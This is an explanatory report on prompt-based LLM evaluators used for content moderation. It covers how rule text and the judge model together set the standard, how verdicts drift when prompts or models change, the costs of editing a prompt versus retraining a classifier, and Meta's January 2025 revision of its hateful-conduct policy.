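# Updating prompt-based AI evaluators as ethical standards change, and checking for silent drift

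## What a prompt-based evaluator is and where its standard sits

A prompt-based evaluator is a large language model (LLM) that judges text, images or another model's behaviour by rules in its prompt, the text it receives as input each time it runs. A forum can use one to decide which posts to take down, and an AI developer can use one to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Researchers usually call it an LLM judge, and engineers call it a guardrail when its verdicts block content. Its operators can change the rules by editing the prompt. This matters because ethical standards change. For example, a forum may decide to stop allowing a kind of joke it once tolerated. The edit can take minutes, but checking that the verdicts have changed as intended, and in no other way, takes much longer.

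An evaluator consists of a language model, called the judge model, and a prompt that tells it how to judge. The part of the prompt that states the standard is called the rule text. Companies tend to call this text a policy, while researchers tend to call it a rubric or a set of criteria.

### Inputs, outputs and uses

Suppose a forum has this rule: "Members may joke about mental illness, unless the joke targets a named person." To enforce it with an evaluator, the operator puts that sentence and a post into a prompt and asks an AI model for a verdict in a fixed format.

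Real systems add detail to this design without changing it much. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models built for this job. They take a policy and a piece of content, and return a conclusion and the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy have four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and a few short borderline examples. The policy goes into the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and the case goes into the user message. The operator also chooses the output format, which may be a bare 0 or 1, a category label, or a record that lists the relevant rules and a one-sentence rationale.

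Rule texts vary widely in length. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. They divide each policy into label descriptions (what to detect), rationale (why) and details (how to decide). Rule text can also be published separately from a model. In March 2026, OpenAI released safety policies for teenage users, written as prompts that developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

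A verdict can be a yes or no, a score, a preference between two candidates or a written critique. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that receives a list of policies with every request and returns a separate verdict on each policy, so one post can comply with the rule on harassment and violate the rule on self-harm. Some evaluators also give reasons, which help a human reviewer but can be unreliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. A sensible-looking rationale is therefore weak evidence that the rule text produced the verdict.

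The most visible use of evaluators is content moderation. OpenAI runs an internal tool called Safety Reasoner on the output of its image generator and its video model Sora 2, and blocks unsafe material while the system is still generating it. Another main use is scoring models in tests. When OpenAI measured how often its models produced disallowed content, language models graded each answer against the relevant company policy.

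The third use is preparing training data. Developers turn judges' verdicts into reward signals for other models and use them to filter machine-written training text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separates evaluating a model's outputs from annotating text that no model wrote, for instance to build a dataset. The purpose matters when someone revises a standard. When a forum edits its rule text, the treatment of the next post changes, whereas a developer's edit changes future labels but not models that have already learned from the old ones.

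### Notation, and the contrast with a trained classifier

One line of notation covers all of these uses:

$$v = J(x \mid R, m)$$

Here x is the case, R the rule text, m the judge model and v the verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (Runyang You, Hongru Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula, ŷ = J(x, C), where C is all the material that accompanies the case: rubrics, reference answers and worked examples. This report separates the rule text from C and gives the judge model its own letter, because R and m are the two components that somebody may replace. The rest of the prompt, such as the output format, stays fixed unless stated otherwise. The notation assumes that the evaluator works only from what the prompt contains, whereas most of the survey covers evaluators that look for further evidence before they decide, by running code or searching documents.

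A trained classifier does the same job without any rule text. Its verdict is v = F(x | w), where w stands for the weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how a standard gets into those weights. Policy staff write guidelines, human annotators follow them to label a large number of examples, and training adjusts the weights until the classifier's outputs match the labels. The classifier never receives the guidelines themselves. It learns a boundary between the examples that annotators marked as violations and those they did not, and nobody can read the rule from the weights. Detoxify and Perspective, two widely used detectors of toxic language, are classifiers of this kind.

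A new standard then requires new labels and more training, which takes more time than editing text. Such a classifier also has to apply one standard everywhere. *Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of material that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental-health support platform; a model with fixed categories gives that material the same label for both operators.

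Some models fall between the two types. Llama Guard, a safety model with a built-in list of harms, accepts a policy in its prompt, but it still moderated poorly when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's full policy. A model that accepts rules in its prompt may still apply the standard in its weights.

### A standard in two places

A prompt-based evaluator's standard lies partly in R and partly in the judge model. The forum's rule mentions jokes, mental illness, targeting and named persons but defines none of them, so the model must rely on its training to decide whether a nickname counts as a name, or whether a bitter remark about one's own diagnosis is a joke. A longer rule could define these terms, but the model would still have to interpret the definitions. Models built for this work carry more of the standard in their weights. OpenAI, for example, trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding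 it for reproducing human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. Palla and colleagues point out that a wrong verdict may result from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or an interaction of the two, and that it is hard to tell which.

Two studies from October 2026 seem at first to give opposite results on how much of the standard sits in each place. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judge models grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. They had planted both the weaknesses and the errors in the reports, so they knew the right verdict for each report. Using a checklist written by hand, the judges passed about 96% of the correct reports. Using checklists that a language model had generated for the same systems, they passed about 4%, mostly because these checklists required things that were not part of the task,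 such as advice on repairs. Swapping one judge model for another changed these figures by only a few percentage points.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten judge models on 600 answers to difficult questions and found that the model was the largest source of variation. Two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 4.1% of all items and on 36.5% of the 47 items that divided the judges most. When only the amount of detail in the prompt differed, the disagreement rates were 2.5% and 17.5%.

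The two results are more compatible than they first appear. Asgari and colleagues compared rubrics that stated different standards, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared shorter and longer statements of the same standard, so the prompt could make far less difference in their study. The studies also used different judges. Asgari and colleagues used three models, all from Anthropic, and models from one developer may well agree with each other more than a wider selection would.

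In their own data, the judge model sets the bar wherever the rubric leaves it open. When they replaced the checklist with a general scale from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a pass, the three models passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports. The models applied different standards for a 5, even though the cutoff was precise. So m affects the verdict more as the wording of R gets vaguer or the case gets harder. Ethical rules are full of vague words like "demeaning" and "dangerous", so many of their hard cases depend largely on m.

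### Four things that can change

Suppose the forum's moderators conclude that jokes about violent psychiatric patients do harm even when they name nobody. They change the rule to "Members may joke about mental illness, unless the joke targets a named person or presents people with a mental illness as dangerous." Three invented posts show what the revision should and should not do.

| Post | Old rule | Revised rule |
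|---|---|---|
| "A psychiatric clinic has opened on our street, so the hardware shop has locked up its axes." | allowed | blocked |
| "My depression and I share a flat. It never does the washing-up either." | allowed | allowed |
| "Daniel Marsh has had so many panic attacks that the ambulance crew gave him a loyalty card." | blocked | blocked |

Only the verdict on the clinic joke should change. The depression joke tests whether the evaluator, given a stricter rule, now blocks every joke on the subject, as it might. The joke about Daniel Marsh tests whether the new clause has weakened the old one.

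Four different things can change in a situation like this, and they have different consequences.

The ethical standard changes when the moderators reach a decision. If they then forget to edit the prompt, every verdict stays the same, and the verdict on the clinic joke is now wrong.

The rule text changes when somebody edits it. They may be updating it to match a change in the standard, or only tidying the wording and expecting no effect.

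The judge model changes when the operator moves to another model or the supplier replaces the version behind the same service. The verdicts can then change a lot even if R and x stay exactly the same. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a test in which two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus rated 24 research papers under the same instruction. The older version accepted 95% of them and the newer one accepted 21%.

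The cases change when people start posting different things. A news story may prompt many jokes in slang that the rule's author didn't anticipate and the judge model's training didn't cover. The evaluator still gives the same verdicts on old posts, but it may be wrong more often on the new ones. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement between a fixed judge model and the human policy it should follow, and attributes it to changes in user behaviour, the application's policies or the mix of cases.

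A rise in the share of blocked posts might come from a new prompt, a new model or worse posts on the forum, and these causes can look alike from outside. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates causes experimentally by changing one component at a time. One condition keeps the scoring prompt but uses a smaller model, and the other keeps the model but makes the prompt harsher by adding an instruction to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt.

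### Flips and silent drift

A flip is a change of verdict on the same case after the prompt or the judge model changes. Case x flips when J(x | R₁, m₁) ≠ J(x | R₀, m₀), where the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. The flip is intended if the standard now in force requires the new verdict, and unintended otherwise. Telling them apart requires reference labels, which are the verdicts that the people responsible for the standard have decided are right. On the forum, blocking the clinic joke is an intended flip, and blocking the depression joke would be an unintended one. If the clinic joke stays up after the edit, no flip has occurred, so a count of flips will miss the failure unless it includes flips that should have happened but did not.

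Some changes in verdict are only noise. Asgari and colleagues ran the same judge twice with the same ten-question checklist, on a set of answers that human annotators had found faithful to their sources. With the checklist, the judge failed 29 answers in one run and 34 in the other that it had passed without it. An operator who compares an old prompt with a new one therefore needs to know how many verdicts change when the same prompt is run twice.

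Silent drift is an unintended change in an evaluator's verdicts that the checks in use do not show. Whether drift is silent therefore depends on the checks. For example, the forum might monitor only the share of posts it blocks. If, after a model update, the evaluator blocks 40 harmless jokes it used to pass and passes 40 cruel ones it used to block, that share stays the same and the forum misses the change. A moderator who ran the evaluator on the same set of labelled posts before and after the update would see it.

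*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested a specific form of the idea on essay scoring. The prediction, recorded in advance, was that a new model version would grade more harshly or more leniently while its agreement with human scores stayed equivalent. The prediction failed. None of the five version changes met the paper's test of equivalence, and agreement measurably changed in four of them, so an operator who tracked agreement would have had a warning. But tracking agreement requires human scores for the same essays, and a forum that counts only its blocked posts has no comparable human judgments of its posts.

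## Editing the prompt compared with retraining

Once the forum's moderators have decided to block jokes that present people with a mental illness as dangerous, they have to update the system that judges posts, either by retraining a classifier or by editing an evaluator's rule text. Most of the steps are the same for both methods.

| Step | Retraining a classifier | Editing a prompt |
|---|---|---|
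| State the new standard | New guidelines for annotators | New rule text for the judge model |
| Prepare training examples | Relabel affected examples, collect new ones | None |
| Train | Adjust the weights to the new labels | None |
| Prepare a test | New reference labels | New reference labels |
| Test | Compare verdicts with the reference labels | Compare verdicts with the reference labels |
| Release | Replace the model | Replace the prompt |

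### The steps that disappear and the test that stays

Much of the work in retraining goes into the labels. OpenAI describes gathering enough training examples as slow and costly, and revising a rule makes some of the existing labels wrong. On the forum, the wrong labels are on posts that annotators marked "allowed" but the new rule forbids. The label doesn't record why a post was acceptable, so somebody has to search for these posts among all the others. The classifier will keep learning the old standard from any that are missed.

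Some systems that need no training still require this search. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that relies on a library of labelled cases instead of training a model. For each new post, it retrieves similar cases, and each one that is similar enough counts as one vote. Twenty senior moderators label the first cases over five rounds, and a batch enters the library only if their agreement exceeds 95%. When the policy changes, the operators search for affected cases by keyword and similarity of meaning, and moderators then correct the labels and written reasons one by one.

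Rule text also removes the search. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, argues that editing a policy document turns moderation from a machine-learning problem into a policy-writing problem. It also argues that far more people in moderation teams can write policy than train models.

An edited prompt still has to be tested against human judgments. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels sampled posts so that a platform can estimate how much of its content breaks each policy. Before the platform uses an estimate, the labels produced by the model and prompt together have to be close enough to those of policy experts, with a separate tolerance for each policy. The check uses the majority verdict of three human reviewers, which itself differs measurably from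 a single reviewer's verdict. The operators later repeat the check on fresh labels. A test set can be much smaller than a training set, but the forum's moderators still have to agree on the right verdict for the clinic joke and many posts like it.

### From stored corrections to written policies

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to change a language model's values without training it, in *Revision Transformers*. They argued that most users could not afford to retrain a large model, and that a single round of training could never suit everyone because moral values differ between people and change over time. Their system keeps corrections in an editable store outside the model. For each question, it finds the stored entry closest in meaning and, if the match is close enough, places that entry before the question. A user who objects to flying can store a sentence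 about the environmental harm of air travel, and the model then receives that sentence whenever somebody asks whether to travel by plane.

Friedrich and colleagues tested this on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of moral judgements. Without a store of corrections, the T0 model's approval or disapproval matched the collection's in 63% of cases. With a store of 398,468 entries, the match rose to 86%, and a selection of 29,825 entries gave the same result. Adding about 3,000 entries, chosen for questions on which the store had offered nothing relevant, raised it to 91%. The researchers simulated user feedback with labelled examples from the collection, so the method avoided retraining but still used tens of thousands of labels.

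The store can fail because it lacks a suitable entry, the search misses the entry, or the model does not use it. A malicious user could also reverse an entry's meaning while leaving it just as easy to retrieve. Friedrich and colleagues thought some values should not be editable this way, and that revising them should require an organised update of the model's weights.

A written policy needs far fewer entries because one sentence can cover cases that nobody has listed, but the model must be able to apply a general rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) reported that GPT-4 could. In the process it describes, policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples using only the guideline. The experts then study the disagreements, ask the model for its reasons, clarify the wording and repeat these steps until they are satisfied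 with the results.

OpenAI claimed that this cut the cycle of policy changes "from months to hours", but published no measurement to support the figure. The old cycle included rounds of labelling and feedback by human moderators as well as training time. In an interview for Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, stressed that a company would no longer need to recruit a large group of moderators to develop a policy. According to the same article, OpenAI had found GPT-4 less effective than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained ones.

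### Editing moral judgements in the weights

Another option is "model editing", which changes a specific judgement inside the model. Researchers developed it to change what a model states as fact, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tests it on moral judgements, using some 1,200 edits written with the help of GPT-4 and divided among deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Each edit replaces a conventional judgement with an unusual one. For example, one is meant to make the model say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

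The study compared five methods on GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did worst. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.63 for producing the new judgement in the original wording and 0.16 when the description of the action changed. ROME, which calculates a small change to the weights of one layer, scored 1.0 on the original wording but only 0.27 on the reworded actions. The methods that leave the original weights unchanged did much better on the reworded actions. LoRA, which trains small add-on components, scored 0.86, and IKE, which places demonstrations of the new judgement in the prompt, scored 0.81. IKE was weaker when the linking phrase changed, for instance from "demonstrates" to "exemplifies", scoring 0.57 against 0.93 for LoRA and 0.79 for ROME.

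Almost every case an evaluator judges is worded differently, so an edit that works for one phrase but fails for its paraphrase is of little use to a moderator. Larger models may do somewhat better. On a smaller set of broad actions, ROME scored 0.30 with GPT2-XL and 0.47 with Llama-2-7b. But both models are old, and completing a sentence with a single judgement is very different from applying a policy to a post. The edits seemed to leave neighbouring judgements almost unchanged, which would be a real advantage if it held up, but Ripa and Davies call their test of side effects limited. On this evidence, editing the weights directly is not yet as good an option as retraining or writing a new prompt.

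### What gpt-oss-safeguard achieved

OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, are the best-documented case of a judge model built for policies that change. In the hardest of OpenAI's three tests, each model received several policies at once and had to label a text under all of them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. If a post breaks only the harassment rule and the model also marks it as breaking the self-harm rule, the whole answer is wrong. *AdaGuard*'s training reward is similarly strict, giving full credit only for the exact list of violated rules.

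The other two tests used OpenAI's published moderation data from 2022 and ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot. Their results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are violations with the share of violations that the model flags.

| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
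| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% score counts a case as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly, so the model may get far more than 46.3% of its individual verdicts right. If it judged each policy correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of fifteen policies right in 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, of cases. With five policies, the same 46% would imply about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI does not say how many policies it supplied, so an operator can use the column to rank the models but not to estimate how often a verdict under one policy will be wrong.

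The safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models OpenAI made them from by 11 to 14 percentage points, so training in how to apply policies helps a good deal, and a developer has to do it only once. The smaller safeguard model led gpt-5-thinking by 0.4 points, which is too little to show that it is better. On ToxicChat, where OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt, gpt-5-thinking beat both safeguard models.

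OpenAI names two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and OpenAI suggests that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It gives no figures for the difference in performance. Second, reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power, which makes the model hard to apply to everything on a platform. In some of its launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning.

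### Training without human labels

More recent work suggests that retraining may not have to wait for annotators. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts from a rule and a few unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini identifies how cases under the rule can vary, then writes borderline cases and proposes a label for each. One copy of the model defends each label to two other copies acting as judges. Unless both judges accept the label, the system rewrites or drops the case. This process produces 1,000 labelled examples for fine-tuning a smaller model.

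Mazza and Levi compared these models with prompted ones on four tasks: spotting a customer who repeats the same message, protecting employees' locations, checking an AI system's plan against its instructions, and recognising health advice. The table gives accuracy on the human-labelled test cases.

| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, prompted | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |
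| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |

Both fine-tuned models beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on every task. But GPT-5-mini, which produced their training examples, roughly matches them on three of the four tasks when given the rule in a prompt. On those three, the main benefit of fine-tuning is getting the same judgement from a cheaper model. Health advice is the only task where fine-tuning adds much accuracy, and the prompted GPT-4.1 also reached 85% there.

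The test sets are small, between 112 and 200 cases, so the eight-point gap on privacy between Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-safeguard is only about nine verdicts. Most of the rules are also narrower than a typical ethical standard. "Never disclose the GPS coordinate locations of individual employees" leaves less to interpretation than a ban on demeaning jokes. Mazza and Levi work for Plurai, the company that publishes the method. Even so, the result changes how retraining compares with editing the prompt, because retraining loses its most laborious step if a machine can turn new rule text into training data. The debate is essential to the method, since accuracy on human-labelled cases fell from 85% to 58% without any check on the labels. People still had to label or verify the test cases.

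### When prompting is cheaper

A prompted model usually needs more computation for each case because it has to process the policy every time and often reasons before it answers. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that took 73 milliseconds in its slowest configuration, compared with 486 for a guard model with 8 billion, while its accuracy stayed fairly close to that of the best larger models. *LPG* (2026) reports that guardrails that reason are three to four times slower than those that do not. Retraining takes a lot of resources each time the standard changes, but few for each case after that.

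The number of cases between two changes decides which bill is higher. Let C be the cost of retraining once, and d the extra cost per case of the prompted model. Both routes pay for new rules and for testing, so if those costs are about equal they drop out. The break-even point is

$$N^* = \frac{C}{d}$$

Suppose retraining costs $20,000 and the prompted model costs $0.001 more per case (both prices are invented). Then N* is 20 million, so prompting is cheaper only if the standard changes again before the system has judged that many cases. A forum with 10,000 posts a day would take more than five years to reach 20 million, and a platform with five million posts a day would take four days.

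If machine-written labels brought the cost of retraining down to $1,000, the break-even point would fall to one million cases. Developers can also reduce the extra cost per case by training a small model once to follow whatever rules the prompt contains, as *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does for images. *CoPE* describes its model as about 1% of the size of the largest general models.

Over 20 million cases, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy means 200,000 more wrong verdicts, which could easily matter more to a platform than $20,000. Delay, however, favors editing the prompt, because while a team relabels and retrains, the old classifier keeps allowing posts that the moderators have already decided to block.

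### Legibility, reversal and mixed systems

A moderator can read the forum's revised rule, object to the word "dangerous" and propose a better one, whereas a classifier has no wording to discuss. The rule text can also move to another model. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter against leaks of confidential data through coding assistants, gives one unchanged policy file to four different models and compares their verdicts on the same 927 prompts. With a classifier, a new model has to learn the standard again from the labels. But part of a prompt-based evaluator's standard lies in the judge model, and that part is no easier to read than a classifier.

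An operator who has kept the old classifier can restore it as quickly as an old prompt, but editing a prompt also lets the operator undo only part of an update. If the new clause on dangerousness proves too broad, the moderators can delete it and keep another clause that they added on the same day. If a classifier learned both changes in one round of training, restoring the old version removes both. Restoring an old prompt brings back the old verdicts only if the judge model has stayed the same.

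For a new or unsettled standard, these advantages probably outweigh some loss of accuracy. OpenAI recommends reasoning from a policy when harms are changing quickly, when the subject is too subtle for small classifiers, when there are too few examples to train on, or when high-quality labels with explanations matter more than speed. A classifier is a better fit for a stable rule that a platform applies to millions of posts a day. A platform could enforce a revised rule immediately by editing the prompt, collect verdicts and human corrections while the wording settles, and later train a classifier on them. OpenAI proposed a similar approach in 2023, using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

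The two kinds of system can also work together. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers that pick out everything on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then checks only that material against the detailed policy. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that users do not have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts the text as it learns more about the risks.

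With this division of labour, if the first classifier passes on 5% of cases and its own cost is negligible, the extra cost in the example above falls from $0.001 to $0.00005 per case, and the break-even point rises to 400 million cases. However, editing the prompt is no longer enough for some changes. Suppose the forum's first classifier picks out posts about mental illness. The moderators can change what people may say about mental illness by editing the prompt alone. But if they extend the rule to jokes about learning disabilities, many of those posts won't reach the evaluator until somebody retrains the first classifier.

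## Turning a changed ethical standard into rule text

An ethical standard can change when a parliament passes a law, a professional body revises its code, a platform makes a decision, or evidence shows that a community now judges certain cases differently. Someone then has to turn that change into sentences that a judge model can apply.

The source of a changed standard determines what the operator has to work from. A law comes with official wording and a start date, but its terms are usually too general to decide individual posts, so the operator has to work out the verdicts. Evidence about a community's views provides verdicts but no wording. If the forum polled its members and found that most of them now object to the clinic joke, the moderators would still have to work out whether people object to the axes, the word "psychiatric", or the suggestion that patients are violent. Professional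 standards can reach an evaluator through members of the profession. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes HealthBench, a test in which a language model grades medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. If medical guidance changes, somebody has to revise those criteria too.

A changed standard is simplest to turn into rule text when it comes from the platform's own decision, because the same company sets the standard and writes the rule. People can still fiercely dispute the decision.

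### Meta's revision of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its "hate speech" policy and renamed it "hateful conduct". The table compares the text Meta published in February 2024 with the current text, Meta's *Hateful conduct*. A protected group is one whose members share a characteristic such as religion, disability or sexual orientation.

| Subject | February 2024 | Current text |
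|---|---|---|
| Calling a protected group mentally ill | Banned | Banned, except "when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| Excluding a protected group from jobs | Banned | Banned, but users may argue for limits by gender in military, police and teaching jobs, and by sexual orientation on religious grounds |
| Describing women as household objects | Banned by name | Not mentioned |
| Reason for the policy | Hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote offline violence | No such sentence |

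Meta justifies the exception for mental illness by citing political and religious debate about transgender people and homosexuality, and casual use of words like "weird". Fortune (2025) reported that the exception now lets users call gay people mentally ill.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the company's old restrictions on topics like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He said a movement for inclusion had increasingly been used to shut out people with different ideas (transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, welcomed the changes. It cited Meta's belief that 10–20% of its daily removals were mistakes, and its argument that users should be able to post anything people can say on television or in Congress.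 Tech Policy Press' opinion piece *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes That Transcend Politics* praised the looser rules as support for freer expression in society generally.

GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy organisation, said the revision abandoned content moderation norms and warned that it would make Meta's platforms unsafe. Sharma (2025) argued in *Meta's recent changes to its Hateful Conduct Community Standards place marginalised groups* that the revision probably breaches Meta's duties under the UK's Online Safety Act. If so, the law and the company's decision require different rule texts. The law scholar Kate Klonick told The Intercept (2025) that the new rules were no more neutral than the old ones and that Meta was pandering to one political party.

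Supporters mostly worry about political and religious speech that Meta used to remove, while critics mostly worry about the people it insults. Some arguments on both sides are weak. Mistaken removals are a reason to enforce rules more accurately, but they don't show that the rules banned the wrong things. According to Fortune, Meta cited "recent elections" as a catalyst, but an election result is poor evidence of whether users think it's acceptable to call gay people mentally ill. Within days of the change, critics were predicting harm that no one could yet have measured.

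Some early reactions also came before people had read the rules. EFF, a digital-rights group, admitted that it had been wrong to respond to Zuckerberg's video before Meta's documents reflected the changes. Even a careful comparison of the texts can mislead. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) listed comparisons of Black people to farm equipment as newly allowed, because the line banning them was gone. Meta's current text bans the comparison under a different heading, as a harmful stereotype.

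Suppose a platform gives an evaluator Meta's 2024 text and later replaces it with the current version. The verdict on "Gay people are mentally ill" is meant to change from blocked to allowed, even if GLAAD is right that the standard has become worse. The evaluator applies whatever rule its editor writes, and tests can show that it does so correctly, but not that the new rule is an improvement. A company with human moderators at least has to explain a new rule to them, as Meta began to do two days after the announcement. An edited prompt can change millions of verdicts before anyone but its author has read it, so it matters who may approve the edit.

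### Why moderators' guidance is often too vague for a model

Meta supplements its public policy with internal guidelines for moderators. Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reported on the guidelines on what the revision allows in practice. The earlier policy, which also had internal guidelines, banned "unqualified behavioral statements" that present a protected group as violent criminals. CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, summarises the internal definition. A statement is qualified, and therefore acceptable, if it uses statistics, refers to individuals or describes direct experience. It is unqualified if it attributes the behaviour to all or most of the group. Moderators can decide most cases with these definitions, but a model given only the public text must guess what "unqualified" means.

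Palla and colleagues at Spotify explain why this gap is so common. People who write guidance for human moderators can rely on training, discussion and shared experience to fill it in. Annotators test a draft on hypothetical cases and report what confuses them. On the forum, every moderator might know that a username counts as a name because they settled the question in conversation last year, though nobody added it to the rule. A trained classifier can pick up some of this unwritten practice from thousands of labels, and having so many helps average out mistakes. With a prompt-based evaluator, the prompt has to convey all of that practice.

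Palla and colleagues describe converting a policy into a prompt as one of five challenges. The others are models' sensitivity to prompt structure and format, the temptation to write rules that suit the model, the blurring of roles between policy staff and engineers, and the difficulty of tracing a wrong verdict to its cause. Engineers with no policy training may alter the policy when they adjust a prompt, and policy staff now need to understand how models behave.

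Adding detail to a policy prompt helps, up to a point. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled, adding more facts and examples to the policy description at each step. Average accuracy rose, though by different amounts for different kinds of violation. But OpenAI reports that while gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens (fragments of words), early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) work best. Anyone who compresses a policy as long as Meta's to that length has to decide which exceptions to leave out, and so changes the standard. OpenAI also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

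Making a rule clearer can also distort the standard. Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will prefer simple rules because models apply them consistently, and that this will make moderation more uniform. They compare this with American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a common code pushed local stations towards the same mainstream norms. The forum could ban every joke that mentions both a diagnosis and a weapon. A model could easily apply this rule, but it would block this invented post, in which a member with schizophrenia mocks the stereotype: "In films, people with my diagnosis creep about with knives. I haven't had the energy to butter toast since March." To catch rules that are too crude, Palla and colleagues recommend a library of difficult real cases, including satire and regional references. They also propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and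 the reason for it.

### Splitting a policy into yes/no questions

Breaking a rule into smaller judgements can make it more precise. Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this at LinkedIn, described in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*. They treat a policy as a set of themes, turn each theme into one or more yes/no questions, and combine the answers with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a spam policy might ban advertisements for human organs, recreational drugs and cryptocurrency. If the company decides to allow cryptocurrency advertisements and ban those for medicines, it deletes one question and adds another.

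The forum's revised rule needs three questions:

- q₁: Does the post joke about mental illness?
- q₂: Does the joke target a named person?
- q₃: Does the joke present people with a mental illness as dangerous?

Only q₃ is new. If B₀ and B₁ stand for "block the post" under the old and the revised rule, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", then

$$B_0 = q_1 \land q_2 \qquad\qquad B_1 = q_1 \land (q_2 \lor q_3)$$

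| Post | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | Old verdict | Revised verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic and axes | yes | no | yes | allowed | blocked |
| Sharing a flat with depression | yes | no | no | allowed | allowed |
| Daniel Marsh's loyalty card | yes | yes | no | blocked | blocked |
| Knives and toast | yes | no | unclear | allowed | depends on q₃ |

As long as the answers to q₁ and q₂ stay the same, the new question can block more posts but can't release any, so the joke about Daniel Marsh stays blocked even if the model misjudges the danger. A moderator can also see which answer led to a wrong verdict.

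This protection requires the model to answer each question separately. If all three are in one prompt, a new question may affect the answers to the old ones. OpenAI found that each additional policy in a gpt-oss-safeguard prompt caused a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. Separate questions cost more, and Mullick and colleagues reduce the cost by asking first about the policy's common intent, such as whether a post promotes or sells anything, and asking the detailed questions only if the answer is "yes". On the forum, q₁ would be the first question, since most posts contain no joke about mental illness.

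Mullick and colleagues still had to train their model, a small one by current standards, to answer yes/no questions about posts. They then simulated a policy change by testing it on kinds of spam absent from the training data. With the threshold set so that 95% of flagged comments were real violations, the question method found 34% of the violations on average, compared with 11% for an ordinary classifier that had also seen no examples of the new kinds. Without a policy change, the figures were 48% and 41%. The questions helped most after a change, but the system still missed two-thirds of the violations. It also handled some new questions much better than others. One version found 52% of the offers of animal products but 21% of those involving human body parts. Newer models would probably do better, but an operator should still check each new question separately.

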